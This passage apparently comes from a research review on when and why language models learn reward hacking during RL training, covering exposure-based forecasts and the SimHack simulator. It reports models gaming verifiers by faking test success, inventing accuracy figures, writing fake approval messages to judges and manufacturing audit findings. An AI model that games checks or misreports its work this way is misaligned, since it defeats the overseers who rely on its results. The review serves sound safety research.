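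Agents also exploited other simulator flaws, for example by running out of the play area while shielding themselves with boxes. Surfing is the only one of these exploits with a published date. The Q*bert bug is another case where the discovery is well documented but the steps leading up to it are not.

### One model family, two outcomes

The `run_tests()` loophole provides better evidence on timing. Researchers trained Qwen3 4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems using GRPO with 256 rollouts per step. Before training, the model used the loophole, or tried to, in only 0.09% of answers. In every run without countermeasures, exploits began to outnumber correct answers after about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model exploited the loophole on about 79% of evaluation problems.

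Rarity can't account for most of this delay. At a rate of 0.09%, an attempt should occur about once every four steps, so the first 80 steps would contain about 18 attempts even without reinforcement. The delays are also too similar across runs. If each delay ended with a single chance rollout and the average were 90 steps, only about 8% of delays would end between steps 80 and 100. Slow growth from a small but steady supply of attempts fits much better.

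A further experiment tested, in effect, whether attempting exploits lowers a model's reward. A perfectly accurate monitor removed every successful exploit from the updates, so the model never learned from one. Attempts still became more common, and about 0.9% of final answers were successful exploits. If attempts had lowered reward substantially, they should have died out. An attempt loses little reward here because a failed exploit earns as much as an honest failure. When the researchers penalised exploits instead of removing them, the exploit rate stayed near zero.

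When the penalty came from a less accurate monitor, one that was right 90% of the time, whether the model learned the exploit depended on chance, and it did so in one of three otherwise identical runs. In that run, the monitor missed a few exploits around step 50, and these briefly earned more reward than the average answer. By step 100, exploits made up about a fifth of rollouts. Their average reward was then 0.8, because the nine in ten that were caught got 0.5 and the one in ten that was missed got 3.5. That average was still higher than the reward for an honest attempt that failed.

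EleutherAI got the opposite result with larger models from the same family. It mostly trained the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3 on about 750 coding problems, and tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, and different mixtures of exploits. In its example run, the measure of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward. Part of that rise wasn't hacking, because some of the weak verifiers accepted honest attempts that had bugs.

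Capability is an unlikely explanation, because the 4B model that found the `run_tests()` loophole was the smallest of the three. The number of exploits is more plausible. The LeetCode environment has a single loophole that works on every problem, while EleutherAI spread 26 kinds across its problems. If each kind applied to an equal share of problems and had the same 0.09% starting rate, a batch of 256 would contain an attempt at a given kind about once in 113 steps, instead of once in four. The exploits also ranged from inserting a particular string as a comment to altering the inputs from which the verifier computes its expected answers, so success with one might not help with another. This fits EleutherAI's suspicion about poor generalisation.

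The comparison still can't isolate the cause, because the prompts, problems, verifiers and training settings all differed. An experiment that varied only the number of exploit types, with the same model and the same average starting rate, would test the explanation directly.

### When models already know the exploit

Researchers can also tell a model about an exploit before reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 to study whether learning to hack makes a model misbehave in other ways. They trained some models on synthetic documents describing exploits and put the description in the prompt for others. They then trained the models on coding tasks with reinforcement learning.

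In 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The three exploits were returning an object that compares as equal to anything, exiting with a success code before the tests run, and altering the test report. The prompts that described these exploits also told the model not to use them.

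| Source of knowledge | Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Learned to hack in most settings | Learned to hack in most settings |
| About 70,000 documents | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| Documents and prompt | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

The GPT-OSS results are the strongest evidence in these cases that starting behaviour matters apart from the reward. The models never learned to hack with documents alone but did when the prompt also described the exploits, even though the exploits and the reward for using them were the same. The description could have made the models more likely to start an exploit or better at finishing one, so the result doesn't rule out a valley.

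Measurements before reinforcement learning also showed that the models could know about an exploit without being likely to use it. After training on the documents, the models mentioned the specific exploits in 25% to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. Yet they used the exploits extremely rarely unless the prompt described or encouraged them. Asking a model whether it knows an exploit would therefore be a poor way to predict whether training will find it. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents which discuss hacking without demonstrating it can raise or lower the rate of hacking, depending on what they suggest about the model.

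Golechha and colleagues had to change the setup to get consistent hacking. They switched to harder problems, keeping a set on which the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only about 5%. The harder problems helped most with the more capable models, as the competition account predicts. For the models trained on documents, they also enlarged the GRPO groups and raised the upper clipping limit. Both changes should help a model learn a rare exploit, but the team made them together, so their separate effects are unknown.

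Their results also bear on a prediction that had seemed untested, that the starting-policy penalty delays one-choice exploits but speeds up those that need practice. In a sweep over four penalty strengths, Olmo 32B learned to hack faster when the penalty was weaker. This fits the prediction for one-choice exploits, which makes sense because the prompts had already explained what to do. A sweep with exploits that the prompts don't describe could still show the opposite.

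The wording of the prompt also affected when the model learned to hack. Olmo 7B learned to hack in all six runs with different instructions, and soonest when the prompt encouraged it. In some long runs, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and it then learned to hack again more reliably. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this. The collapse could just as well come from unstable training. On a plot it looks like a valley between two strategies, but such a valley would come before the model first learned to hack.

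### Finished models and production runs

Tests on finished models show how common hacking is after training, but not when it began. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs or building a data pipeline, in environments where shortcuts were available. DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. In one case, R1-Zero read the script that checked its work, found that the script required a trained model but never opened it, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

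The two models share an architecture and pretraining data, but V3's later training relied mostly on worked examples, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning directly on the base model. The comparison strongly suggests that reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate, although other parts of the training differed too. The rate did not necessarily grow from 0.6% to 13.9% during that training, because R1-Zero started from the base model rather than the finished V3, and its own starting rate is unknown. The size of the gap is uncertain, since the 95% interval for V3 runs from 0.1% to 2.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks, so a high rate is not inevitable in a modern model.

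Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the available exploits. Honest solutions then took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12, and exploit rates rose in all 13 models. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and V3's from 0.6% to 3.9%. The difficulty of honest solutions relative to exploits therefore affects how often models exploit after training as well as during it.

An abrupt shift can also come from the tasks rather than the model. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, the exploit rate rose moderately up to four steps and sharply at five. The fifth step in each family was the first that the model couldn't check for itself, because the grader used hidden data. A forecaster who saw only chain length might mistake the jump for a threshold in the model's ability to plan.

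The companies that train the largest models publish much less about timing. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of hacking. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had begun leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, including on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had learned in environments whose prompts did mention one. It also added many disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

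The model had not learned this behaviour at the earlier checkpoint, so the behaviour was learned and detected within three days of training. The number of steps and the starting rate are unpublished, so we can't tell from this case whether there was a plateau or a valley. The case does show that one environment can raise the starting rate of an exploit in another, which forecasting each environment separately would miss.

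By spring 2026, Anthropic was adding environments faster than it could check them, and exploitable rewards and setup errors were appearing more quickly than its staff could remove or repair them. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments. That figure includes broken tasks and configuration errors as well as reward hacking, so it doesn't measure the share of environments in which a model found an exploit. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings and left flawed environments in use.

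In September, Anthropic added that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. This may be partly because exploits are getting longer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that several sources report exploits taking more, and more complex, steps. If so, the completion rate will matter more, and counts of finished exploits will be less useful for predicting what a slightly better model would do.

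In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, a newer case from Anthropic's alignment blog, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to find hidden faults in other models. They first rewarded this auditor for how concerning its findings looked, then tried a simple reward on targets with a planted bad behaviour. The auditor hacked both, by manufacturing alarming results or by announcing conclusions it had not established. The first reward may have been easy to hack because an auditor has few honest ways to score highly when a target has little wrong with it. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same target resisted hacking better, but the auditor still needed practice on harmless targets to keep it from raising false alarms. Rosu and Wang do not report when either exploit began.

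### Runs that leave no record

Researchers rarely publish training runs in which no exploit appeared. EleutherAI's account is an exception, as is the finding by Khalifa and colleagues that six of eight models didn't learn to exploit Countdown-Code through reinforcement learning alone. Because most such runs go unpublished, exploits look easier to find than they are, and the typical time to discovery looks shorter.

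Suppose that the starting probabilities of exploits are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from one in ten million to one in a hundred, and that each exploit gets one run of 76,800 rollouts. If these probabilities stayed fixed during the run, about 63% of the exploits would turn up. If researchers published only those, the median starting probability in the literature would be about 1 in 3,700, compared with a true median of about 1 in 32,000. The bias would be even larger if researchers reported only exploits that took hold, since Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that this takes hundreds of rewarded responses.

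The choice of experiment adds to the bias. Researchers who want to study hacking need a model that hacks, so they adjust the setup until one does. Golechha and colleagues made their problems harder and encouraged exploration. EleutherAI turned to supervised fine-tuning on exploits, and used it again in its later study of early indicators. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments to see how hacking would affect its wider behaviour, choosing environments that models had already hacked or reviewers had found hackable. These choices are sensible for studying the consequences of hacking, but the resulting exploit rates don't measure how often an ordinary run would find an exploit.

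The "never" cases are also weak evidence because they rest on few repeated runs. Golechha and colleagues trained each GPT-OSS model on documents, then ran it with two random seeds. A model that learned to hack in half of all such runs would still have a one in four chance of not hacking in either.

Other gaps bias the record in the opposite direction, because people can miss an exploit that a model has found. Pan and colleagues list the shooting penalty in Riverraid as a harmless proxy, yet some of their agents found a bug that freezes the plane at the start of a level, where it can survive without shooting. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training, but the tendency may have developed earlier. When a company spots an exploit early and rolls back the run, nobody learns whether the exploit would have become dominant.

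Improvements in finished models are hard to interpret for the same reason. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers may have removed more loopholes before training, leaving fewer exploits to discover. The same drop could occur with just as many exploits to discover if later training suppressed the habit, or if the models found exploits the testers didn't recognise.

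Unsuccessful runs would still be useful. If a run ends at step 300 without hacking, any onset would come after step 300. Statisticians call this a *censored* observation and have standard methods for combining it with known onsets, as in medical trials that end while some patients are still alive. To use these methods, researchers would need to publish the length of each run, the number of rollouts, the loopholes they knew to be open and how often the model exploited each one at the start. They could then use EleutherAI's failed attempts to set a lower limit on the onset of each of its 26 kinds of exploit.

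## Forecasting which loophole is exploited first

A forecaster who knows how often a model already produces each exploit, and how often the verifier rewards it, may be able to predict which will take hold first. Most published audits measure only how often the verifier rewards an exploit. Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all the error rates in their survey come from fixed sets of answers, whereas during training the verifier scores whatever the policy currently produces.

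Testing the verifier alone can give a misleading forecast. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested language-model judges with 13 kinds of worthless answer, such as stray symbols and gibberish, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model against several of the judges. One judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accepted stray symbols on 24% of problems and gibberish on 21%, but the model did not learn to exploit it. When they fine-tuned this judge to be more accurate, it accepted gibberish half as often, yet after about 450 iterations the model began to exploit it with both single symbols and gibberish. They suspected that the model was too weak to exploit the original judge.

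### Counting rewarded exploits

In a study from November 2026, Lyu and colleagues combine the two rates into one number. An exploit's *exposure* is the number of times per training step that the starting policy would be expected to produce it and earn the reward:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{acceptance rate},$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts per step, 256 in their runs.

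Suppose a model gives 256 answers per step. In 2% of them it claims, without showing any work, that its advanced algorithms have confirmed the result, and the judge accepts this 61% of the time. The exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or 3.1 rewarded exploits per step. In another 0.5% of answers, the model declares the answer correct and promises a proof that it never gives. The judge accepts this 90% of the time, for an exposure of 1.2. The forecast is that the first exploit will take hold before the second, even though the judge accepts the second more often.

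If an exploit takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewarded responses, the exploit that accumulates them fastest should take hold first. Doubling the rate of rewarded responses should then halve the time before an exploit takes hold, as in the $1/p$ law for plain policy gradients.

### Separating propensity from acceptance

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, with eight answers to each of 32 prompts per step, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. They tracked 14 exploit patterns, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues. Examples are a lone "{", the bare opening "Thought process:" and a fake system message with an order to approve the answer. A response counted as an exploit only if the pattern made up nearly all of it, which excluded real attempts at the problem.

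The model almost never produces these patterns by itself. They made up 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, so their combined exposure would be below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every one. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers trained three models this way and rotated the percentages so that every pattern got each one once, regardless of how often the judges accept it.

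The rotation changes an exploit's exposure without changing the judge. For example, the judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepts "{" on 85% of problems and accepts almost nothing else. If each model's propensity matches the dose, the exposure of "{" is about 0.7, 2.6 and 8.7 in the three models.

Before training, Lyu and colleagues recorded the exposure of every pattern. They measured acceptance by showing each judge the exact string on 471 problems, and propensity by sampling 4,000 answers, about 5% of what a run generates.

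The 36 main runs consisted of 24 core runs, nine runs with held-out judges and three controls whose model had seen no patterns. The core runs used four judges and were split equally between hard and easy problems. The held-out runs used three other judges and only hard problems. Ten further runs tested forecasts under new conditions. In four, a rule blocked one pattern, as a developer might patch a known flaw. In the other six, the fine-tuning data contained only two patterns. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that the pattern with the higher exposure had either the lower acceptance rate or the lower propensity.

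### Which pattern came first

An exploit took hold in 12 of the 33 seeded main runs, by the study's 5-point threshold. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the pattern with the highest exposure. The table shows how often each way of ranking the patterns correctly predicted the first exploit.

| Ranking by | Main runs with an exploit (12) | Runs with one pattern blocked (4) | Two-pattern runs (6) | AUROC, core runs |
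|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 | 0.974 |
| Acceptance rate | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.847 |

The last column instead shows how well each score separates the patterns that took hold from those that did not. It gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen pattern that took hold has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. The two patterns may come from different runs. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 24 core runs contain 336 combinations of run and pattern, of which nine took hold, so there are 2,943 pairs to compare. Exposure ranks roughly 77 of these pairs incorrectly, and acceptance rate roughly 185.

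Acceptance rate does well on this measure partly because many of the comparisons are easy. A quarter of the combinations involve xVerify, a judge that accepts no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, so acceptance rate alone is enough to predict that those patterns will fail. Propensity matters more when comparing patterns that a judge does accept. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity. Treating judges that are less accurate on ordinary answers as more exploitable gives an AUROC of 0.379, which is worse than guessing.

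The 12 successes are not independent, because the runs share three starting models. Adding the two-pattern runs, each with its own model, brings the number of models to nine. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in every run for all nine models, propensity for four and acceptance rate for two. But the results don't establish that a simple product is the best formula. In the 12 main runs, weighting the logarithm of propensity anywhere from about half to 1.7 times as heavily as the logarithm of acceptance rate would also have ranked the actual first exploit at the top in every run.

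Exposure also helps explain the puzzle of the two judges. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted the exact string "{" 63% of the time, and the original judge accepted it 13% of the time. Huang and colleagues had averaged over many stray symbols and found rates of 30% for the fine-tuned judge and 24% for the original, which hid most of the gap. Training reinforces the particular strings a policy produces, and a string's acceptance rate can differ from its category's average by up to 67 percentage points. On hard problems, policies trained from all three starting models exploited the fine-tuned judge. Only one of them also exploited the original judge, and it was the only one in which a pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92.

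### The lowest exposure and the date of onset

In the main runs, no pattern took hold if its exposure was below 1.92 rewarded exploits per step. Of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems, 13 had a pattern at or above this level, and an exploit took hold in 12 of those. None took hold in the other eight runs.

This is partly circular, because 1.92 is the lowest exposure of any exploit that took hold in the core runs. The nine runs with held-out judges were a real test of this threshold, and it correctly predicted whether an exploit would take hold in eight of them. In the ninth, a pattern with an exposure of 2.74 never took hold.

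For the first exploit in each run, Lyu and colleagues fitted the onset step $t$ to the exposure $x$ and obtained

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}.$$

The predicted onset is around step 138 for an exposure of 2, step 67 for an exposure of 4 and step 33 for an exposure of 8. The 90% prediction window runs from about half the predicted step to nearly twice it. Across the 14 exploits that took hold in the main runs, the rank correlation with onset is −0.84 for exposure, −0.51 for propensity and −0.43 for acceptance rate.

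The formula suggests that the 1.92 floor depends on the length of the run. It predicts onset at step 281 for an exposure of 1, so weaker patterns might well take hold in a run of 1,000 steps. But the fit uses only runs in which an exploit took hold, which probably makes its predicted onsets too early for weak patterns. Some weak patterns may also never take hold, because the seeded strings tended to become rarer during training unless the judge accepted them.

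### Hard problems and a refined score

All the exploits took hold on hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. In seven of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in the set of problems, an exploit took hold on the hard set but not on the easy one. Some patterns on easy problems did not take hold despite exposures as high as 9.4, for which the formula gives an onset around step 28.

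The judges accepted the patterns in 14.7% of cases on both sets. But an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems, where fewer of the other answers in its group earn the reward. The two sets also come from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

Exposure ignores this effect because it counts every reward equally. Lyu and colleagues therefore also tested a refined score that subtracts the average acceptance of the model's answers:

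$$\text{propensity} \times \frac{a-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}.$$

Here $a$ is the pattern's acceptance rate and $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. The fraction is the average advantage of an attempt, as in the earlier comparison of hard and easy prompts. For the claim about advanced algorithms, this advantage is 0.98 if the judge accepts 21% of the model's answers, as it does on hard problems, and −0.06 if the judge accepts 64%, as it does on easy ones.

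The refined score raises the AUROC on the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly by giving lower ranks to the patterns that failed on easy problems. It predicts the same first exploit as exposure in all 12 main runs. It was a secondary analysis, but it has no fitted parameters.

### Forecasts for patched judges and two-pattern models

In two of the four runs with a blocked pattern, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest acceptance rate, and the first exploit was the same as in the original run. In a third, the rule blocked the original first exploit, and the pattern with the next-highest exposure replaced it, as predicted.

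The forecast was wrong in the fourth run, where exposure predicted that the fake system message would be exploited first. The judge accepted that message 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the model's answers in general, and it never became common. The refined score avoids this mistake but wrongly predicts the unproven declaration of correctness, which had an exposure of 2.15. The claim about advanced algorithms, with an exposure of 2.04, was exploited first.

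In the two runs where the rule blocked the original first exploit, another took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a similar shift during training. When researchers patched two of three kinds of exploit after about 180 steps, hacking concentrated on the third. In another branch, a correct reward cut the hacking rate to 3% in 80 steps. After the flawed reward returned, the rate reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A patch can therefore delay hacking only briefly if other exploits remain open.

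The two-pattern runs test the product most clearly because, in every one, acceptance rate or propensity alone predicted the wrong pattern. The table lists each run's patterns with their exposures in brackets. "Algorithms" stands for the claim about advanced algorithms and "declaration" for the unproven declaration of correctness.

| Patterns | Predicted onset (90% window) | First onset | Later onset |
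|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms (3.33), declaration (1.35) | 82 (44–153) | Algorithms, step 60 | None |
| Algorithms (3.37), declaration (0.89) | 81 (43–151) | Algorithms, step 50 | Declaration, step 70 |
| "{" (4.33), "Thought process:" (1.46) | 62 (33–117) | "{", step 40 | "Thought process:", step 50 |
| "{" (4.55), "Thought process:" (1.24) | 59 (32–111) | "{", step 40 | "Thought process:", step 170 |
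| Declaration (3.23), system message (1.43) | 84 (45–158) | Declaration, step 60 | None |
| Declaration (3.66), system message (1.55) | 74 (40–139) | Declaration, step 50 | None |

All six forecasts for the two-pattern runs got the order right, but these cases were fairly easy because the favoured pattern always had more than twice the exposure of the other. Lyu and colleagues dropped an earlier pairing because resampling their measurements often changed which pattern ranked first on each score. The two-pattern runs therefore don't show how well exposure separates patterns when their exposures are similar. In the run where the forecast failed, two of the three leading patterns were within about 5% of each other.

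The predicted timing was less accurate than the predicted order. Every onset fell inside its window, but the windows were wide, and every exploit began early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The exploits collected rewards at 2.1 to 3.4 times their starting exposure, compared with 1.2 to 2.6 times for the first exploits in the main runs. Perhaps they spread faster because they had less competition.

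### How a second exploit takes over

In three of the two-pattern runs, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300. Its starting exposure was between 0.89 and 1.46, so the 1.92 floor doesn't apply to later exploits.

As the first exploit spreads, it changes the advantage of each exploit. At the start of the runs with the algorithms claim, the judge accepts about 21% of answers overall, and it accepts answers with the claim or the declaration more often. The claim has an average advantage of 0.98 and the declaration has one of 1.69, but the claim is several times as common and spreads first. Once the claim fills nearly every group, the average acceptance rate is close to the claim's own rate of 61%, and the claim's advantage falls to about zero. The declaration has an acceptance rate of 90%, so it still has an average advantage of 0.59 and can keep spreading.

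In Rad and colleagues' idealised model of GRPO, if several kinds of answer earn the reward equally often, the one with the highest starting probability eventually dominates. A kind that starts out less likely can therefore take over for good in this model only if it earns the reward more often. Lyu and colleagues saw later exploits take hold in six runs, including two main runs and one with a blocked pattern, and in all six the later pattern had the higher acceptance rate.

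To take over, the rival must also keep appearing in the model's answers until the first exploit has spread. In the first run in the table, the declaration disappeared from the answers and never took over. In the second run it took over, although its starting exposure was a third lower. Exposure before training is thus a poor guide to which exploit a long run will end with. A forecaster could instead measure the rates again after the first exploit has spread, and look for patterns that the policy still produces and that are accepted more often.

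### Exploits inside ordinary answers

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) also found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that both propensity and acceptance matter. They planted flaws in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", one small model learned to write code with made-up output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 86% under a correct checker. Another small model never wrote "python" in training and learned normally. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models that had exploited the flaw no longer did so.

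Some of their other results don't fit a forecast based on exposure. The phrase "let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of a model's answers before training. With 256 rollouts per step and every answer containing the phrase accepted, about 15 answers per step would be rewarded for it, far above Lyu and colleagues' floor. Yet the model stopped using the phrase and learned to solve the problems. The phrase "add the first", which was slightly rarer at 5.1%, did spread.

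Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would have under a correct checker. This advantage was positive for "add the first" and negative for "let me verify". Wang and colleagues explained onset with an odds ratio that measures a similar link with honest success. Its ordering of the biases held when they varied the bonus for the planted bias from 0.3 to 1.0. Lyu and colleagues' patterns replace the whole answer, so they can't benefit from good work in the same response. Exposure may be a less reliable predictor for exploits that appear within otherwise ordinary answers, such as flattery or a favoured format.

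### Artificial propensities and known patterns

Lyu and colleagues have not tested exposure on an exploit that arose naturally. Their unseeded policy did not exploit any judge within 300 steps. In the main runs, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The two-pattern runs used 3% to 3.8%, which is closer to the 1.2% of cheating examples that Khalifa and colleagues found in their own fine-tuning data. Huang and colleagues' model found exploits without seeding, but they did not measure its propensities beforehand.

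The evidence that raising propensity causes exploitation is also limited. In the core runs, patterns took hold in none of 112 cases at the lowest dose, two at the middle dose and seven at the highest. A randomisation test gives a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. All nine cases involved four of the 14 patterns, so the design could hardly have produced a much stronger result.

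Lyu and colleagues also knew every pattern in advance and had a detector for each. For a known pattern, the audit takes little effort and is informative. If the pattern appears in none of the 4,000 sampled answers, its exposure is at most 0.19, with 95% confidence. An exploit missing from the list of known patterns gets no score, even if the model produces it often and the judge always accepts it.

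## Forecasting when an exploit takes over by simulating the training recipe

Exposure ranks the exploits that compete within one training run. A developer planning a run may instead know about a loophole they can't close in every environment, and need to know how long the model can train before it mostly cheats. Penalising the exploit is risky because the model may learn to hide it from the detector. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues therefore tried to forecast from the training recipe when the exploit would take over, so that a developer could choose a recipe in which this happens late.

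If $H_t$ is the share of rollouts that hack at step $t$, the onset is

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\}.$$

The forecast is a probability distribution over $t_{50}$. The forecaster may sample answers from the starting policy but may not train it under the recipe in question. Instead, they learn from *reference runs*, which are finished runs in the same environment, usually with a smaller model or settings that use less compute.

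### How the simulator works

SimHack doesn't model the network's weights. For each training prompt, it keeps only three probabilities: that the answer is correct, that it hacks, and that it does neither. One simulated step goes like this:

1. Take the next prompts in the recipe's order.
2. Draw outcomes for each prompt at random from its current probabilities, as many as the recipe has rollouts.
3. Compute each outcome's advantage within its group, as in GRPO.
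4. Use the correct and hacking outcomes to shift the probabilities of every prompt, including prompts outside the batch.

Repeating these steps to the end of the run gives one hacking curve and one onset. Deng and colleagues simulate each recipe 100 times to get a distribution.

The last step uses learned links between prompts, which determine how much a rewarded hack on one prompt raises the chance of hacking on another. With 992 prompts, separate links for every pair would require nearly eight million numbers. SimHack instead uses a *low-rank* model, which gives each prompt short lists of numbers for its influence on other prompts and for its own susceptibility, then multiplies and adds these to get the strength of each link. Fitting the model means choosing the numbers that make the outcomes at each step of the reference runs as probable as possible.

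Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has shifted the logit of an outcome on a prompt, measured relative to "neither". Leaving out a term that smooths changes over several steps, the update is

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \Delta + \rho\,(A\Delta + b).$$

Here $b$ is the push through the links, $A$ amplifies or shrinks the shift training has already produced, and $\rho$ varies with the learning rate. Both $A$ and $b$ depend on the outcomes in the batch.

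An experiment on a much smaller model gives independent evidence that links between prompts matter. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted one wrong answer per problem, and they varied how many problems shared a wrong answer. At first, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. This fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, but ended at 16%, with wide variation between runs, when the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64. When they gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing an answer no longer mattered. When problems share parameters, those that accept an answer tend to make it more likely on the others, and those that reject it tend to make it less likely.

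### One update with invented numbers

Suppose a prompt starts with a 10% chance of a correct answer and a 1% chance of a hack, and a training step samples two correct answers, one hack and 13 failures. The correct answers and the hack each receive a reward of 3.5, and each failure receives 0.5. The group mean is 1.06 and the standard deviation is 1.17, so a reward of 3.5 gives an advantage of 2.08. Averaged over the 16 rollouts, the correct answers contribute a signal of 0.26 and the hack contributes 0.13.

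For simplicity, suppose the batch has one prompt, $\rho$ is 1 and there is no smoothing. This is the first step, so $\Delta$ is zero and $A$ has no effect yet. For the hacking logit, the learned links multiply the hacking signal by 5 and the correct signal by −1, so the logit rises by 5 × 0.13 − 0.26, or 0.39. For the correct logit, they multiply the correct signal by 1 and the hacking signal by −0.5, so the logit rises by 0.26 − 0.5 × 0.13, or about 0.20.

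| Outcome | Probability before | Rollouts | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 2 | +0.20 | 11.8% |
| Hacking | 1% | 1 | +0.39 | 1.4% |
| Neither | 89% | 13 | 0 | 86.7% |

If a second prompt had the same starting probabilities but links half as strong, its hacking rate would rise from 1% to 1.2% even though it was not in the batch.

This draw was unlikely, because with a 1% chance of hacking per rollout, only 15% of groups of 16 contain a hack. If that rollout had failed instead of hacking, the correct answers alone would have lowered the chance of hacking to 0.7%. Differences like this accumulate over the early steps, so runs with identical recipes can have very different onsets.

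### Accuracy on unseen recipes

Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs of 33 recipes, with more than 19 million rollouts, using the 0.6B and 4B versions of Qwen3. In 305 of the runs, the loophole was the `run_tests()` flaw. In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests and asked for the most minimalist code. The environment also gave full reward to code that passed only those examples, so a model could exploit it by hard-coding the expected outputs.

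For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6B model, all with the same recipe. They then forecast eight recipes for the 4B model and compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each. As a baseline, they used five of each recipe's real runs to predict the median onset of the other five, and averaged over 100 random splits.

| Recipe for the 4B model | SimHack's error | Error from five real runs |
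|---|---|---|
| Random order, as in the reference runs | 14% | 28% |
| A different random order | 13% | 17% |
| Most hack-prone prompts first | 8% | 27% |
| Most hack-prone prompts last | 18% | 45% |
| Easiest prompts first | 10% | 9% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 16 | 19% | 40% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8% | 22% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The zeros in the learning-rate row probably mean that hacking never reached half of rollouts, in which case the study records the last step as the onset. SimHack was right about that recipe, but predicting that hacking won't reach that level is easier than predicting the step when it will. Excluding that recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

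A simulation can beat real runs of the recipe because onset varies so much that five runs give a poor estimate of the median, and the five held-out runs are equally noisy. If the study had compared means, a forecast equal to the mean of all ten runs would always have half the baseline's error, because that mean lies midway between the means of the two groups. SimHack's error is about half the baseline's, so its forecasts of the typical onset are roughly as good as this test can show.

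SimHack also ranked the recipes better than the five runs did, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual median onset of 0.85, compared with 0.67. With only eight recipes, the true correlation for SimHack could be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to almost 1.

A developer who wants to stop a run before hacking takes over should care more about unusually early onsets. Deng and colleagues therefore scored forecasts of the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. The score penalises a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. SimHack's average loss on this score was 7.9%, barely better than the baseline's 8.3%, and it did worse than the baseline on three of the eight recipes.

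The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the 4B model, which take about 49 each. The simulations themselves use almost no compute. But SimHack also needs the starting probabilities for every prompt. To measure them, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of the 992 prompts. This involves no training, but it produces about a million answers, as many as roughly 20 runs of the 4B model generate. The same measurements can be used for every recipe with the same starting policy, so the method is worthwhile when a developer wants to compare many recipes.

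### Rollouts, learning rate and prompt order

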